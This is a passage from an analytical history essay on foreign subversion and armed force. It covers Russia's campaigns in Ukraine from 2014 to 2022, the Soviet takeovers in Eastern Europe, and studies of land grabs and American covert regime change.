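Wealthy business owners, known as oligarchs, also affected the outcome because they employed much of the population and had politicians in their debt. The new government made one of them, Ihor Kolomoisky, governor of Dnipropetrovsk, next to Donetsk. He sent squads to round up pro-Russian agitators and paid for volunteer battalions. Rinat Akhmetov, the largest employer in the Donbas, hoped at first that the unrest would win the regions more autonomy and leave him in charge of Donetsk. He waited until May to send thousands of steelworkers to patrol the port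 of Mariupol.

Semchuk's *Oligarchs and Separatist Trajectories* (2021) compares 47 municipalities in Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv and argues that such choices decided where separatists took over. In her account, a region's main industries affected how readily its oligarchs accepted a new government. Mining and metals dominated the Donbas, while farming and food companies were important in Kharkiv. Fear also played a part. *The Kharkiv oblast* (2015), from the Polish research centre OSW, says that the war in the Donbas persuaded Kharkiv's elites to act against separatism. This is a better explanation for Kharkiv's continued calm than for the first defeat of its separatists, which came before Girkin reached Sloviansk.

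The political scientist Serhiy Kudelia wrote in 2014 that the conflict had mainly internal causes, but he changed his mind after years of fieldwork in the region. He told Kovalchuk (2025), in *The Beginning of the Russian Invasion in the Spring of 2014*, that Girkin and other Russian agents were critical to the outbreak of the armed conflict but too few to take the Donbas without local help. Most mayors had no strong pro-Russian beliefs. They had begun to accept the new government in March, but in April they cooperated with whichever armed men were closest.

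Kudelia also criticises Ukraine's military response. Protests were fading by the end of March, but the "Anti-Terrorist Operation" that began on 14 April brought soldiers into confrontations with crowds, and the deaths and injuries that followed revived support for the separatists. The soldiers were not ready to face crowds, and local people and separatists captured six armoured vehicles from an elite airborne brigade without a fight. Resistance worked better in towns such as Svatove, in the Luhansk region, where the mayor and local landowners organised pro-Ukrainian residents. In the towns where resistance succeeded, Ukrainian forces stayed outside but near enough to give residents confidence.

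Kharkiv and Donetsk differed in public opinion, police, oligarchs and the arrival of armed Russians, so no single cause explains their different outcomes. The timing suggests that speed mattered a great deal. Ukraine retook the Kharkiv building before the separatists had an armed force to defend it, but moved too late in the Donbas.

### Regular troops in August

Historians still do not know whether Girkin was acting on orders from Moscow. Kofman and colleagues report that he may have been working for Konstantin Malofeev, a Russian billionaire who wanted to restore the empire. Russia's control is clearer from the following month. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had jurisdiction over the separatist areas from 11 May 2014, the day the separatists held referendums on independence (*The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses*, 2025).

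Russian propaganda did not produce the mass uprising the separatists needed. According to studies of surveys and television signals summarised by Kofman and colleagues, Russian broadcasts increased hostility to the Ukrainian government but did little to mobilise support for separatism. Russia instead sent volunteers, then tanks and air-defence systems.

Girkin's men retreated from Sloviansk on 5 July 2014, and by August Ukrainian forces were close to separating Donetsk from Luhansk. On 24 August Russia sent in perhaps 4,000 regular troops, who defeated the Ukrainians at Ilovaisk. A ceasefire signed in Minsk in September soon broke down, and after another Ukrainian defeat, at Debaltseve in February 2015, the two sides agreed to a second one.

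### The Minsk agreements

The second agreement, Minsk II, required Ukraine to give the separatist areas special status and to amend its constitution to decentralise power. Kofman and colleagues argue that Russia had wanted this from the start. In March 2014 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had publicly called for a federal Ukraine whose regions would have their own economic ties with neighbouring countries. If the Donbas returned to Ukraine on such terms, Russia would have allies inside the state who could obstruct a move towards the West.

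Russia won battles that led Ukraine to sign the Minsk agreements, but it could not get Ukraine's parliament to carry them out. In August 2015 deputies gave preliminary approval to the constitutional change the agreements required, but they never passed it. A grenade attack outside parliament during the vote killed four guardsmen. In February 2019 parliament wrote the aim of joining the EU and NATO into the constitution. Later that year President Volodymyr Zelensky accepted a formula for elections in the occupied areas, but protesters accused him of capitulation and the plan stalled. Russia did benefit in one way, because the unresolved war gave NATO members a reason to delay admitting Ukraine.

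### Medvedchuk's party and television channels

Russia also had allies in Ukrainian politics. The best known was Viktor Medvedchuk, whose daughter is Putin's godchild. His party, Opposition Platform – For Life, came second in the 2019 parliamentary election with 13 per cent of the vote. Three television news channels, formally owned by one of his associates, promoted its views. The party led some polls in January 2021.

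On 2 February 2021 Zelensky took the channels off the air by imposing sanctions on their owner. Supporters called this self-defence against Russian propaganda, while critics objected that he had closed news media without a court ruling. In May prosecutors charged Medvedchuk with treason, and a court put him under house arrest.

The party never came close to controlling foreign policy. Its support peaked at about a fifth of decided voters, and no large party would govern with it. Its success depended on access to television and elections, which the Ukrainian government could restrict. Russia massed troops near Ukraine that spring, withdrew some of them, and began a larger build-up in October. Sanshiro Hosaka argues that Russia turned to force in Crimea after covert influence had failed, an explanation that may fit this sequence better than it fits 2014. But Russia may also have had other motives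 for the build-up, including Ukraine's growing military ties with NATO countries.

### Power cuts and NotPetya

Russian hackers attacked Ukraine throughout these years. In 2014 they disrupted the election commission's system for compiling results, forcing officials to count by hand. Later attacks did more damage.

| Date | Target | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Regional electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
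| December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv | Part of the capital lost power for about an hour |
| June 2017 | Users of Ukrainian accounting software (the NotPetya attack) | Computers wiped in Ukraine and worldwide, with losses of roughly $10 billion |
| February 2022 | Viasat satellite network | Modems permanently disabled across Europe as the invasion began |
| March 2022 | Ukrtelecom, an internet provider | More than 80 per cent of customers offline for almost a day |

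The power cuts were technically impressive but too short to turn voters against their government. NotPetya cost companies far more, including many outside Ukraine, and several Western governments publicly blamed Russia for it. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, concludes that Russia's campaign of covert warfare, hacking and older forms of subversion failed in its main aim of stopping Ukraine's pro-Western foreign policy. The attacks may even have helped the defenders, who had almost a decade of practice by 2022.

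The Viasat attack had the best chance of affecting the war, because Ukraine's army used the network. Early reports described a "massive loss of communications", but Ukrainian security officials later said that troops had switched to other channels. The hackers who disabled Ukrtelecom used the login details of an employee in occupied territory, so their attack depended on the Russian army's advance.

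### The plan for February 2022

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research centre, has published the fullest reconstruction of what Russia expected in 2022. According to its November 2022 report, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2022), Russia planned to invade Ukraine over ten days and annex it by August. In *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023) describe the role planned for Russia's agents, relying mainly on captured documents and interviews with Ukrainian security officials. The officials had some reason to make the networks they uncovered look formidable, and many of the claims about individuals were accusations not yet proved in court.

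In July 2021 Russia's security service, the FSB, apparently received orders to plan an occupation. It expanded its Ukraine section from around two dozen people to more than 200. That autumn Russian agents in Ukraine took short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where they met their handlers. Ukrainian investigators accuse Andriy Derkach, a member of parliament, of taking $3–4 million a month from Russian military intelligence to set up security firms that would guide Russian troops into towns. They also accuse Oleg Kulinich, a general in Ukraine's security service, of suppressing intelligence about an attack from Crimea.

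The plan had several steps:

1. Before the invasion, agents would press Zelensky to give up on joining NATO. This was supposed to provoke protests like those of 2013–14, which paid provocateurs would turn violent.
2. As Russian troops crossed the border, officials working for Russia would stop answering messages or leave their posts, cutting the government off from its forces. Others would urge local commanders to give in and save lives.
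3. Russian troops would occupy Kyiv within 72 hours and capture the country's leaders.
4. Medvedchuk and other members of parliament would start a "movement for peace", pass resolutions calling for surrender and govern under Russian control.

The first step failed. Zelensky did not give up on NATO, and Western governments told Ukraine what Russia was planning and published some of it. In January 2022 Ukrainian police arrested an officer accused of organising the violent protests. Watling and colleagues write that senior Russian intelligence officials recommended waiting until the summer because the conditions were not in place, but Putin went ahead.

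### Where the plan worked

Guards at the Chornobyl nuclear plant, facing a much larger Russian force, asked the plant's head of security what to do, and he advised them to surrender. Russian troops took the site within two hours without a fight. Maschmeyer counts this as a success for subversion, though lightly armed guards at a nuclear site had good reasons to surrender even without a traitor's advice.

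Russian forces also advanced quickly from Crimea. They took Kherson, the first major Ukrainian city to fall, on 2 March 2022, and also captured Melitopol and Berdiansk. Watling and colleagues see the south as the model for the whole invasion, with isolated units, missing orders and officials who urged others not to resist. At the end of March, Zelensky stripped the former head of the security service in Kherson of his rank and called him a traitor. But Ukraine also had few troops in the south, and Russia suppressed air defences there more successfully than elsewhere. Local volunteers died trying to defend Kherson.

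Public sympathy for Russia does not explain the fall of Kherson. In the 2014 survey, the Kherson region had the smallest share of people who wanted to join Russia and the largest share who said they would resist with arms. Residents protested for weeks after the occupation began. Russia found enough collaborators to run an administration, but it held the city only until its army withdrew in November 2022.

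### Why the government in Kyiv survived

In the first three days of the invasion, Ukraine's generals received calls or texts urging them not to fight, often from Russian officers they knew. Most ignored them. Watling and colleagues think Russian planners mistakenly expected Ukrainian units to wait for orders, as their own would have. Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and the army and armed volunteers held the approaches to the city.

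Russia had also recruited many of its helpers for much smaller tasks than supporting an invasion. A police officer might sell information to a Ukrainian official without knowing it went to Moscow, and a smuggler might carry cash over the border. Such helpers had more to lose once Russian tanks and missiles threatened their families. Some members of Patriots for Life, a group of fighters linked to Medvedchuk's circle, publicly condemned the invasion. In Kryvyi Rih, Oleksandr Vilkul, who had been a deputy prime minister under Yanukovych, said he refused a former colleague's offer to change sides, and he organised the city's defence.

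The Russian government had evidence that should have warned it to expect resistance. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that polling for the FSB had found 48 per cent of Ukrainians ready to defend their country, though a planner could read this as meaning that half the population would stay at home. A public survey in December 2021 found that about a third were prepared to resist with arms. That would be roughly ten million adults, far more than an occupying force of fewer than 200,000 could control.

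Russia's agents probably exaggerated their influence, and former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow had reason to encourage an invasion that might return them to power. The error also had earlier causes. In Hvylya's *Russia tried to build an artificial Maidan in Donbas*, Michael Kofman argues that Russian leaders thought Western elites had engineered the 2013–14 uprising and tried to engineer one of their own in the Donbas. They expected elites to decide everything in Ukraine, so they recruited officials and overlooked everyone else. Leonid Reshetnikov, a retired Russian intelligence general, later admitted to "underestimation of the enemy, misunderstanding of the mood and functioning of this territory".

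### Did subversion get a fair test?

The invasion was so badly executed that it may be weak evidence about subversion. Kofman calls its concept of operations unworkable. Russian troops lacked fuel, supplies and advance notice of their mission, even though deception had given them a 12-to-1 advantage north of Kyiv. Watling and colleagues think that if Russia had taken its objectives, many of the agents who froze or disappeared would have acted, and many other Ukrainians would have collaborated.

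They are probably right, given what happened in Kherson. But in that case the army would have captured Kyiv and the agents would have helped to govern it, much as local communists did in the Baltic states in 1940. The plan also required the agents to paralyse the government before Russia had to fight for the capital.

Faith in subversion also contributed to the military failure. Russia sent long, poorly protected columns towards Kyiv because its planners expected little organised resistance. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Kofman describes the operation as an attempt to remove Ukraine's leaders and occupy the country quickly, rather than a prepared campaign against its army. A more cautious plan would have relied less on political collapse and given the troops a better chance.

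The years from 2014 to 2021 are a better test of subversion than 2022, because the failed march on Kyiv could not have affected the results. Russia had agents in Ukraine's security service, a party in parliament, friendly television channels, skilled hackers and an occupied region to bargain with, but it did not get a Ukrainian government that would accept its terms.

### How Ukrainians responded to the pressure

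*Ukrainians Seek Stability After Crimean Crisis* (Ray and Esipova, 2014) reports a Gallup survey from autumn 2014 in which only 4 per cent of Ukrainians supported Crimea's joining Russia. Support for joining NATO rose from under 20 per cent before 2014 to around 60 per cent in early 2022. Parties friendly to Russia also lost support. The Party of Regions and the Communists together won more than 40 per cent of the vote in 2012, three times the share that Medvedchuk's party won in 2019.

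Part of this change occurred because pollsters and election officials could no longer reach Crimea or the occupied Donbas, home to several million of the most pro-Russian voters. Their absence would have made national results more pro-Western even if nobody had changed their mind. It cannot explain the whole shift, because support for NATO also rose in regions that Ukraine still controlled.

Ukrainians' opinion of Russia fell and recovered at different times between 2014 and 2022, and it improved most when Russia was applying the least military pressure. In the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology's regular polls, the share with a positive view fell from 78 per cent in February 2014 to 52 per cent that May, and fell further after the battles of the following winter. By February 2019, when the front had been fairly stable for several years, it had recovered to 57 per cent. It was down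 to 34 per cent in early February 2022, when Russian troops were massed on the border, and to 2 per cent that May.

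## How far the bloodless outcomes depended on armed force

Because Ukraine's army fought in 2022, it was clear that Russia's attack was military as well as political. In most of the earlier cases, the government under pressure never ordered its forces to fight, so it is harder to tell how much the outcome depended on armies.

Foreign force affected these outcomes in four ways. In the Baltic states, much of post-war Eastern Europe and Crimea, foreign troops were already in the country. Austria's leaders faced a credible threat of invasion. In Guatemala, army officers feared a foreign army that was still far away, and Czechoslovakia's president may have feared one too. In Poland and East Germany in 1989, Communist governments could no longer count on the foreign army that had protected them. The table also covers countries whose own security services decided the outcome and, for comparison,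 four cases in which the defenders fought.

| Situation | Case | Foreign troops in the country | Threat from outside | Did the government order its forces to fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops already present | Baltic states, 1940 | Soviet garrisons | Ultimatums backed by a massed army | No |
| | Bulgaria, 1944 | Soviet army, just arriving | Declaration of war | No |
| | Romania, 1945 | Soviet army | Two-hour ultimatum to the king | No |
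| | Hungary, 1945–47 | Soviet army | Mostly unspoken | No |
| | Crimea, 2014 | Russian fleet and arriving units | Warning by telephone, troops near the border | No |
| Invasion threatened | Austria, 1938 | None | Invasion after a deadline | No |
| Force feared but distant | Czechoslovakia, 1948 | None | None from Moscow; hints from Gottwald | No |
| | Guatemala, 1954 | None except CIA-backed exiles | American invasion feared but not announced | Yes, but the army refused |
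| Protector withdrew its force | Poland, 1989 | Soviet garrison | None | No |
| | East Germany, 1989 | More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers | None | Not against the Leipzig march of 9 October |
| Own security services decided | Iran, August 1953 | None | None at the time | Yes, and some units fought |
| | Chile, 1973 | None | None | The armed forces led the coup |
| | Serbia, 2000 | NATO-led force in Kosovo | None at the time; NATO had bombed in 1999 | Yes, but important units refused |
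| | Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, 2003–05 | Foreign bases whose troops took no part | None | No order that the police carried out |
| Defenders fought | Finland, 1939 | None | Demands backed by an army | Yes |
| | Poland, 1944–47 | Soviet army | Open repression | Parts of the underground fought |
| | Donbas, 2014 | Russian fighters, then regular troops | Troops near the border | Yes |
| | Ukraine, 2022 | Russian troops in Crimea and the Donbas | Invasion | Yes |

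In every bloodless case where a foreign army was in the country or about to enter it, the government gave no order to fight. Austrian, Baltic and Ukrainian leaders expected to lose or feared a larger attack, while Hungary's Smallholders had no armed force to command. Árbenz and Milošević did give orders, but their officers refused to carry them out.

### Why successful threats leave little trace

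*Militarized Compellent Threats*, an article introducing a dataset of military threats, treats such threats as attempts to settle disputes peacefully, where "peacefully" means only that nobody had to carry out the threat. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* cites the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's remark that the aggressor is always a lover of peace, since he would rather invade without resistance.

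An invented example shows why force is easy to undercount. A government values its independence at 100. War would do damage worth 30 whether it won or lost, and defeat would leave it no autonomy. Yielding would leave it some local autonomy, worth 10. If *p* is its chance of winning, it should fight only if 100*p* − 30 is greater than 10, so its chance must be above 40 per cent. Against a neighbour with two divisions, its chance might be 50 per cent, so it fights. Against 20 divisions, its chance might be 5 per cent, so it gives in. A historian who looked only for battles would miss the role of force in the second case, even though the neighbour had ten times as many troops.

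Finland and the Baltic states responded differently to Soviet demands in 1939 and 1940. Finland fought, and at least 126,875 Soviet soldiers died, according to Kramer's chapter in Tismaneanu's *Stalinism Revisited*. The Baltic governments yielded, and very few people died in the takeover. Casualty figures alone would therefore understate the Soviet army's role in the Baltic states.

Leaders' recorded fears suggest that they would have decided differently in Austria and Crimea without a foreign army nearby, and the military balance suggests the same for the Baltic states. Such evidence matters because most countries have a foreign army somewhere near them, so counting every nearby army as a cause would overstate the role of force.

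### Land grabs since 1945

Dan Altman has studied how often states gain territory by threatening and how often they just take it. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) compares a state's options to those of an armed robber, who can shoot a man and take his wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack to get it back (a fait accompli). He gives Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a territorial example of brute force, and Germany's gain of the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 as one of coercion.

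States have seized territory much more often than they have gained it by threats. In a 2017 article, Altman counted 112 successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to give up territory. Colas cites Altman's count of 65 cases since 1945 in which states used limited force to take limited territory. Altman's 2026 book uses a set of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center.

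Recent seizures of territory have mostly been small. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) finds that attackers increasingly chose places with few people and no garrison, because taking them was less likely to start a war. The Economist, using Altman's data, reports that violent attempts to take territory, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, have fallen from about one a year to almost none.

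Of the 36 island seizures that Altman counted between 1918 and 2018, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war. In that period, no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure. But islands are easier to take without a war than most places, so this rate does not apply to all land grabs. Altman's book attributes many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong. In 1999, for example, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India fought to recover them although both countries had nuclear weapons.

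Unlike the typical target of a land grab, Crimea had a large population and a Ukrainian garrison. Russia could risk seizing it because it already had troops there and Ukraine's government had just collapsed.

Altman's figures probably understate the importance of threats. His count of 13 includes only public threats, so it misses private and unspoken ones. He also classes attempts to take whole countries as brute force, which would include Austria and the Baltic states even though their governments yielded to ultimatums. The data cover only territory, so they leave out changes of government such as those in Prague and Tehran. Even so, they give little support to the idea that states now win territory without soldiers, because soldiers usually carry out a fait accompli, even if they never fire.

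### The interventions of 1953 and 1956

The Soviet Union later had to fight to keep in power some of the governments it had installed without a major battle. East Germany's government came to power under Soviet occupation. In May 1953 it raised workers' output quotas, and in June strikes in East Berlin grew into a nationwide uprising that peaked on 17 June. The police lost control in many towns until Soviet tanks restored order. At least 55 people died. In his encyclopedia entry *Soviet Bloc*, Kramer writes that the uprising threatened the regime's existence and that Soviet troops were crucial in putting it down.

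Earlier that month, people in Plzeň and a few other Czechoslovak cities had also risen against their government, but the local authorities suppressed them without the Soviet army. The comparison is loose because the East German uprising was much larger. But the contrast is consistent with how each party had come to power, since Czechoslovakia's Communists had built a mass party and taken over the police themselves.

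Hungary's Communist government nearly fell in 1956, when Soviet troops already in the country failed to stop an uprising that began in Budapest on 23 October. The new prime minister, Imre Nagy, brought non-Communist parties back into the government and announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Béla Kovács, the Smallholder whom Soviet soldiers had arrested in 1947, briefly became a minister again. On 4 November a much larger Soviet force attacked and overthrew Nagy's government. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died in the fighting that autumn.

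The Communists had lost support through years of terror and forced industrialisation before these uprisings, so the original takeovers may have depended less on Soviet troops. But Hungary's Communists had lost the free election of 1945 badly, before most of that happened. Salami tactics divided their opponents but did not win the party enough support to survive in 1956 without Soviet troops.

Stalin had no occupying army in Yugoslavia, and he could not control its Communist leader, Josip Broz Tito. After the two quarrelled in 1948, Stalin tried economic pressure, and his aides planned to assassinate Tito. Tito found other trading partners and removed Moscow's supporters from his party. Kramer reports that Soviet officials prepared invasion plans but Stalin did not use them. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, was sure that Stalin would have invaded if the two countries had shared a border.

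Tito had the advantage of distance, and his wartime partisans had also given him an army and a party of his own. Albania, the only other East European country to leave the Soviet bloc before 1989, also had a partisan movement that had taken power largely by itself.

### Moscow's refusal to intervene in 1989

In 1981 Soviet leaders had plans to invade Poland if martial law failed and civil war broke out. By 1989 Gorbachev was unwilling to use force to save Eastern Europe's Communist governments. By the end of that year, Communists in all six of the Soviet Union's allies there had lost power or agreed to free elections.

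Gorbachev hoped to build a bloc that did not depend on coercion, and had not meant to break up the existing one. Kramer argues that military intervention abroad would have undermined Gorbachev's reforms at home. Kramer also thinks Gorbachev "undoubtedly could have succeeded" in preserving the old bloc if he had been determined to, because the Soviet army was still strong enough.

Kramer's claim is convincing for the short term. Soviet troops could probably have kept East Germany's government in office in October 1989, as they had in 1953, but they could not have paid its debts. In Poland, martial law had already failed to eliminate Solidarity or repair the economy. Force might therefore have delayed the collapse by some years without preventing it.

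The loss of Soviet protection explains less about Romania. No Soviet troops had been based there since 1958, and its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had long kept his distance from Moscow. He fell in December 1989 when his army changed sides, and more than a thousand people died. Albania's Communists had left the Soviet bloc decades earlier, but they also lost power in 1992. Economic failure and the example of neighbouring countries also contributed to the collapse of Communist rule.

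### Why eastern Austria did not become Communist

Austria is the best evidence that a Soviet army was not enough to produce a Communist government. Soviet troops reached Vienna in April 1945 and occupied eastern Austria for ten years. American, British and French forces held the rest of the country, and the four powers controlled Vienna jointly. The first post-war government, formed with Soviet approval, had a Communist interior minister, Franz Honner.

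Austria's Communists won only about 5 per cent of the vote and four of 165 seats in the free election of November 1945. Oskar Helmer, a Socialist, took over the interior ministry and began removing Communists from important police posts. When Communists led large strikes in the autumn of 1950, Soviet forces gave them some help but did not overthrow the government, and trade unionists who opposed the strikes cleared the barricades. The Soviet army left in 1955 under a treaty that restored the country's independence, and Austria declared itself neutral.

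Soviet officers arrested people in Austria, much as they had in Hungary. In 1948 they seized Margarethe Ottillinger, a senior official in the economic planning ministry, at the border of their zone, and she did not come home until 1955. But they never tried to remove the cabinet. One government covered all four zones, so a coup in the east would probably have split the country and left most of it to the Western powers. The Communists were also weaker than in Hungary, and they lost control of the police within months.

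Stalin's remark that each power would impose its own system as far as its army could reach was wrong about Austria. The presence of Soviet troops was not enough to bring Communists to power there, though the army might have installed a Communist government in the east if Stalin had ordered it to.

### Was armed force ever unnecessary?

Germany had an army ready to invade Austria, and the Soviet Union and Russia had troops inside the territories they annexed, so none of the territorial cases shows that an army was unnecessary.

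The changes of government are better candidates for cases in which a foreign power won without armed force. No foreign army threatened the governments of Georgia, Ukraine or Kyrgyzstan during their colour revolutions, but outside pressure was probably not decisive, so these cases do not show a foreign power winning without force. In Iran, British and American action was decisive and neither country had an army standing by, but the plotters still needed Iranian soldiers to finish the coup.

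Czechoslovakia is the strongest candidate for an outcome that did not depend on armed force. Stalin had no troops there when he made its government withdraw from the Marshall Plan talks in 1947, but he still used military power by threatening to withhold Soviet protection against Germany. The Communist takeover of February 1948 depended on the Soviet army if Beneš gave way because he feared an invasion, but no direct record settles whether he did. Even if he had no such fear, the Communists needed the police to obey Gottwald's ministers and the Czechoslovak army to stay in its barracks.

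## How often subversion succeeds, and whether it caused these outcomes

Most of the cases so far are well known because a government fell, so they cannot show how often attempts to bring one down succeed. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used declassified files to search for every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. The US-backed side took power in 25 of the covert cases (39 per cent) and four of the overt ones (two-thirds).

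### What O'Rourke counted as success

O'Rourke called an operation a success if the American-backed side took power while it was under way. This rule is easy to apply, but it does not show whether American help caused the outcome. Poland from 1981 to 1989 counts as a success, although Solidarity had millions of members before the CIA sent any money. O'Rourke also treats American action in Chile from 1962 to 1973 as one successful operation, so the failed coup of 1970 is not counted as a failure.

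| Tactic | Attempts | American-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly helping a party in an election | 16 | 12 |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 |
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Assassinating a leader | 3 | 0 |

The attempts add up to more than 64 because some operations used several tactics. O'Rourke doubts that American help decided many of the elections, since the parties that received it in France, Italy and Japan were already ahead in the polls. The help probably mattered more in Chile in 1964, when the United States paid more than half the campaign costs of the winner, Eduardo Frei.

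The record on coups is also less impressive than it looks. O'Rourke cites Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's finding that 48 per cent of all coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. At that rate, 13 attempts would produce nine or more successes by chance about one time in ten. The CIA could also choose plots that looked promising.

Armed dissidents usually failed because they were weak and needed more help than the United States could hide. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on such operations, estimated a 50 per cent chance that security forces had penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of ten people. If each member carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 7 per cent, and a group of 50 would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping penetration.

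American covert operations succeeded against 70 per cent of the US allies they targeted, 43 per cent of the non-aligned states and 10 per cent of the Soviet allies. Friendly countries were easier targets because American agents could move freely and no Soviet security advisers protected the government. Democracies were also vulnerable, because a foreign power can easily pass money to a political party and elected leaders were often unprepared for a coup. The easiest governments to replace were therefore often the least threatening to the United States.

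### Covert and overt operations compared

Only six of the 70 operations were overt. If the 29 successes had been spread among the 70 at random, those six would have had at least four of them about one time in five, so the gap between 39 per cent and two-thirds does not measure the effect of secrecy. The next table sorts O'Rourke's list by purpose, leaving out two operations that the United States cancelled before they began.

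| American purpose | Covert successes | Overt successes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the Soviet Union or its allies | 3 of 23 | 0 of 2 |
| Stop a country from moving to the Soviet side | 12 of 24 | 1 of 1 |
| Keep a country in the Americas under American influence | 10 of 17 | 3 of 3 |

Soviet-bloc targets made up about a third of both groups, so they do not explain the gap. The four successful overt operations, in Lebanon, the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama, all put American troops into a small country, which better explains it. American leaders intervened openly only where they expected to win quickly. The figures therefore compare landing an army with secretly helping local people, and do not isolate the effect of secrecy, which would require comparing secret and open versions of the same operation. In Panama, covert pressure failed between 1987 and 1989, and then an invasion removed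 the government within weeks.

Commitment also differed. In *Roundtable 13-3*, a discussion of O'Rourke's book, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) point out that governments may choose covert action when they do not care enough to intervene openly, and then give it too few resources, which may have caused some operations to fail. O'Rourke thinks leaders accepted the lower odds of success because the costs were so much lower. Grauer finds this hard to reconcile with American leaders approving more operations after the first 18 against the Soviet bloc all failed.

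### What happened afterwards

Successful operations rarely produced a reliable ally. About half of the governments that came to power through them later fell to an assassination, coup, revolution or war. O'Rourke argues that this happened because new leaders faced the same domestic pressures as the old ones, and their opponents called them puppets if they followed American wishes.

Failed covert operations damaged relations more than successful ones. In a typical ten-year period, a country had a 5.2 per cent chance of a military dispute with the United States, meaning a threat, display or use of force. That chance was 5.6 per cent after a successful covert operation and 50 per cent after a failed one. The United States may have chosen targets with which it already expected trouble, so O'Rourke also compared target countries with similar ones that the United States had left alone. Failed operations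 still raised the risk of a dispute, while successful ones made no clear difference. Target countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. Such comparisons cannot account for every difference between the countries.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a general reason why subversion disappoints. An attacker wants three things:

- speed, meaning a short time between starting the operation and seeing its effects
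- intensity, which combines how severe the effects are with how many targets they reach
- control over the institution or computer system it has entered, and over what happens as a result

Subversion works secretly through something that belongs to the target, so gaining speed, larger effects or control tends to mean giving up some of the other two. An agent may need years to win trust inside a ministry. A sponsor in a hurry has to rely on people it barely knows, who may achieve little or do something it did not want. Larger effects require more helpers, any of whom might get caught or follow their own plans. A few trusted agents with modest tasks are easier to control, but they achieve less and take longer.

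Maschmeyer's main case from before the internet is the Prague Spring of 1968, when Czechoslovakia's Communist leader, Alexander Dubček, relaxed censorship and let independent political groups form. Radio Prague International's *UK-held Mitrokhin archives reveal details of KGB operation against Prague Spring* describes how the KGB, the Soviet security service, responded in May with Operation Progress. The KGB sent in "illegals", agents living under false identities, to infiltrate Charles University, two small legal parties and a political club of about 15,000 people. The agents also targeted well-known writers and the head of Czechoslovak television.

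The KGB moved quickly and targeted much of the reform movement, but it could not control what followed. Dubček stayed in office and did not change course, and on the night of 20 August, Soviet and allied troops invaded. Martin (2024), in *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power*, a review of Maschmeyer's book, agrees that the Soviet Union gained speed and intensity at the expense of control.

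Martin adds that subversion worked once the invasion had begun, because a pro-Soviet defence minister ordered the army not to resist. That order may have changed little, since the party leadership also told people not to fight when it condemned the invasion. Moscow's allies in the leadership planned to take power on the night of the invasion but failed. President Ludvík Svoboda, who had kept the army in its barracks as defence minister in 1948, refused to appoint a government of their choosing. Soviet leaders had to let Dubček return to office, but with troops in the country they no longer needed to act quickly, and his party did not replace him until April 1969.

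Martin mainly objects that one case from before the digital age cannot establish a general theory. Many people would say that American operations in Latin America often overcame the trilemma, and Martin calls Crimea a "huge exception" to Russia's failures in Ukraine. Soldiers seized Crimea, which makes it a weak counterexample. In Guatemala, a stronger one, the government fell within a year of Eisenhower approving the operation, and the CIA's candidate took over. But the CIA had little control even there, and according to its own history, it never found out why the government collapsed.

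The trilemma is also hard to test on past cases. Someone who already knows the outcome can blame a failure on whichever of the three properties was missing and attribute a success to luck. In a fair test, raters would score speed, intensity and control without knowing the outcome. Maschmeyer developed a way to measure these properties, but in that article applied it to five cyber operations against Ukraine, not to coups or elections.

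### Success as a reputation

Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde (2021) argue in *What constitutes successful covert action* that success depends partly on how people judge the action. They define a covert action as successful when influential observers judge that it met its goals, the judgement lasts, and few people criticise the methods or the political consequences.

Their examples include the Italian election of 1948, in which the CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats, who won. American officials concluded that the agency had saved Italian democracy, although the United States was also openly supporting the party and linking future aid to a Communist defeat. The CIA's own historians still disagree about the effect of the secret money. The Italian left also had a motive to believe the money had worked, because that helped explain its repeated defeats.

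Where an account starts also affects who gets the credit. The CIA looks more important in accounts of the Iranian coup that begin with Eisenhower's approval in 1953 than in those that begin with British subversion in 1951.

A reputation for success can influence both the target of subversion and the government behind it. Cormac and colleagues note that Árbenz gave in partly because he knew the United States was involved, even though the operation was going badly. The perceived success in Guatemala then encouraged American officials to try similar methods elsewhere.

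Their definition explains why people call an operation a success, but it doesn't show what caused the result. Even if everyone believed the CIA had decided the Italian election, the Christian Democrats might have won without its help.

### The cases ranked

The table ranks the cases by how likely it is that outside pressure was decisive. The rankings are judgements, and adjacent cases could swap places. For Poland and East Germany, the table rates only Western pressure, because the Soviet refusal to use force mattered much more.

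| Case | Was outside pressure decisive? | Main reason | Strongest dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic states, 1940 | Almost certainly | Soviet troops arrived before the "revolutions" | Less isolated rulers might have refused the ultimatums |
| Crimea, 2014 | Almost certainly | Russian soldiers seized the parliament | Years of Russian television had prepared people to accept annexation |
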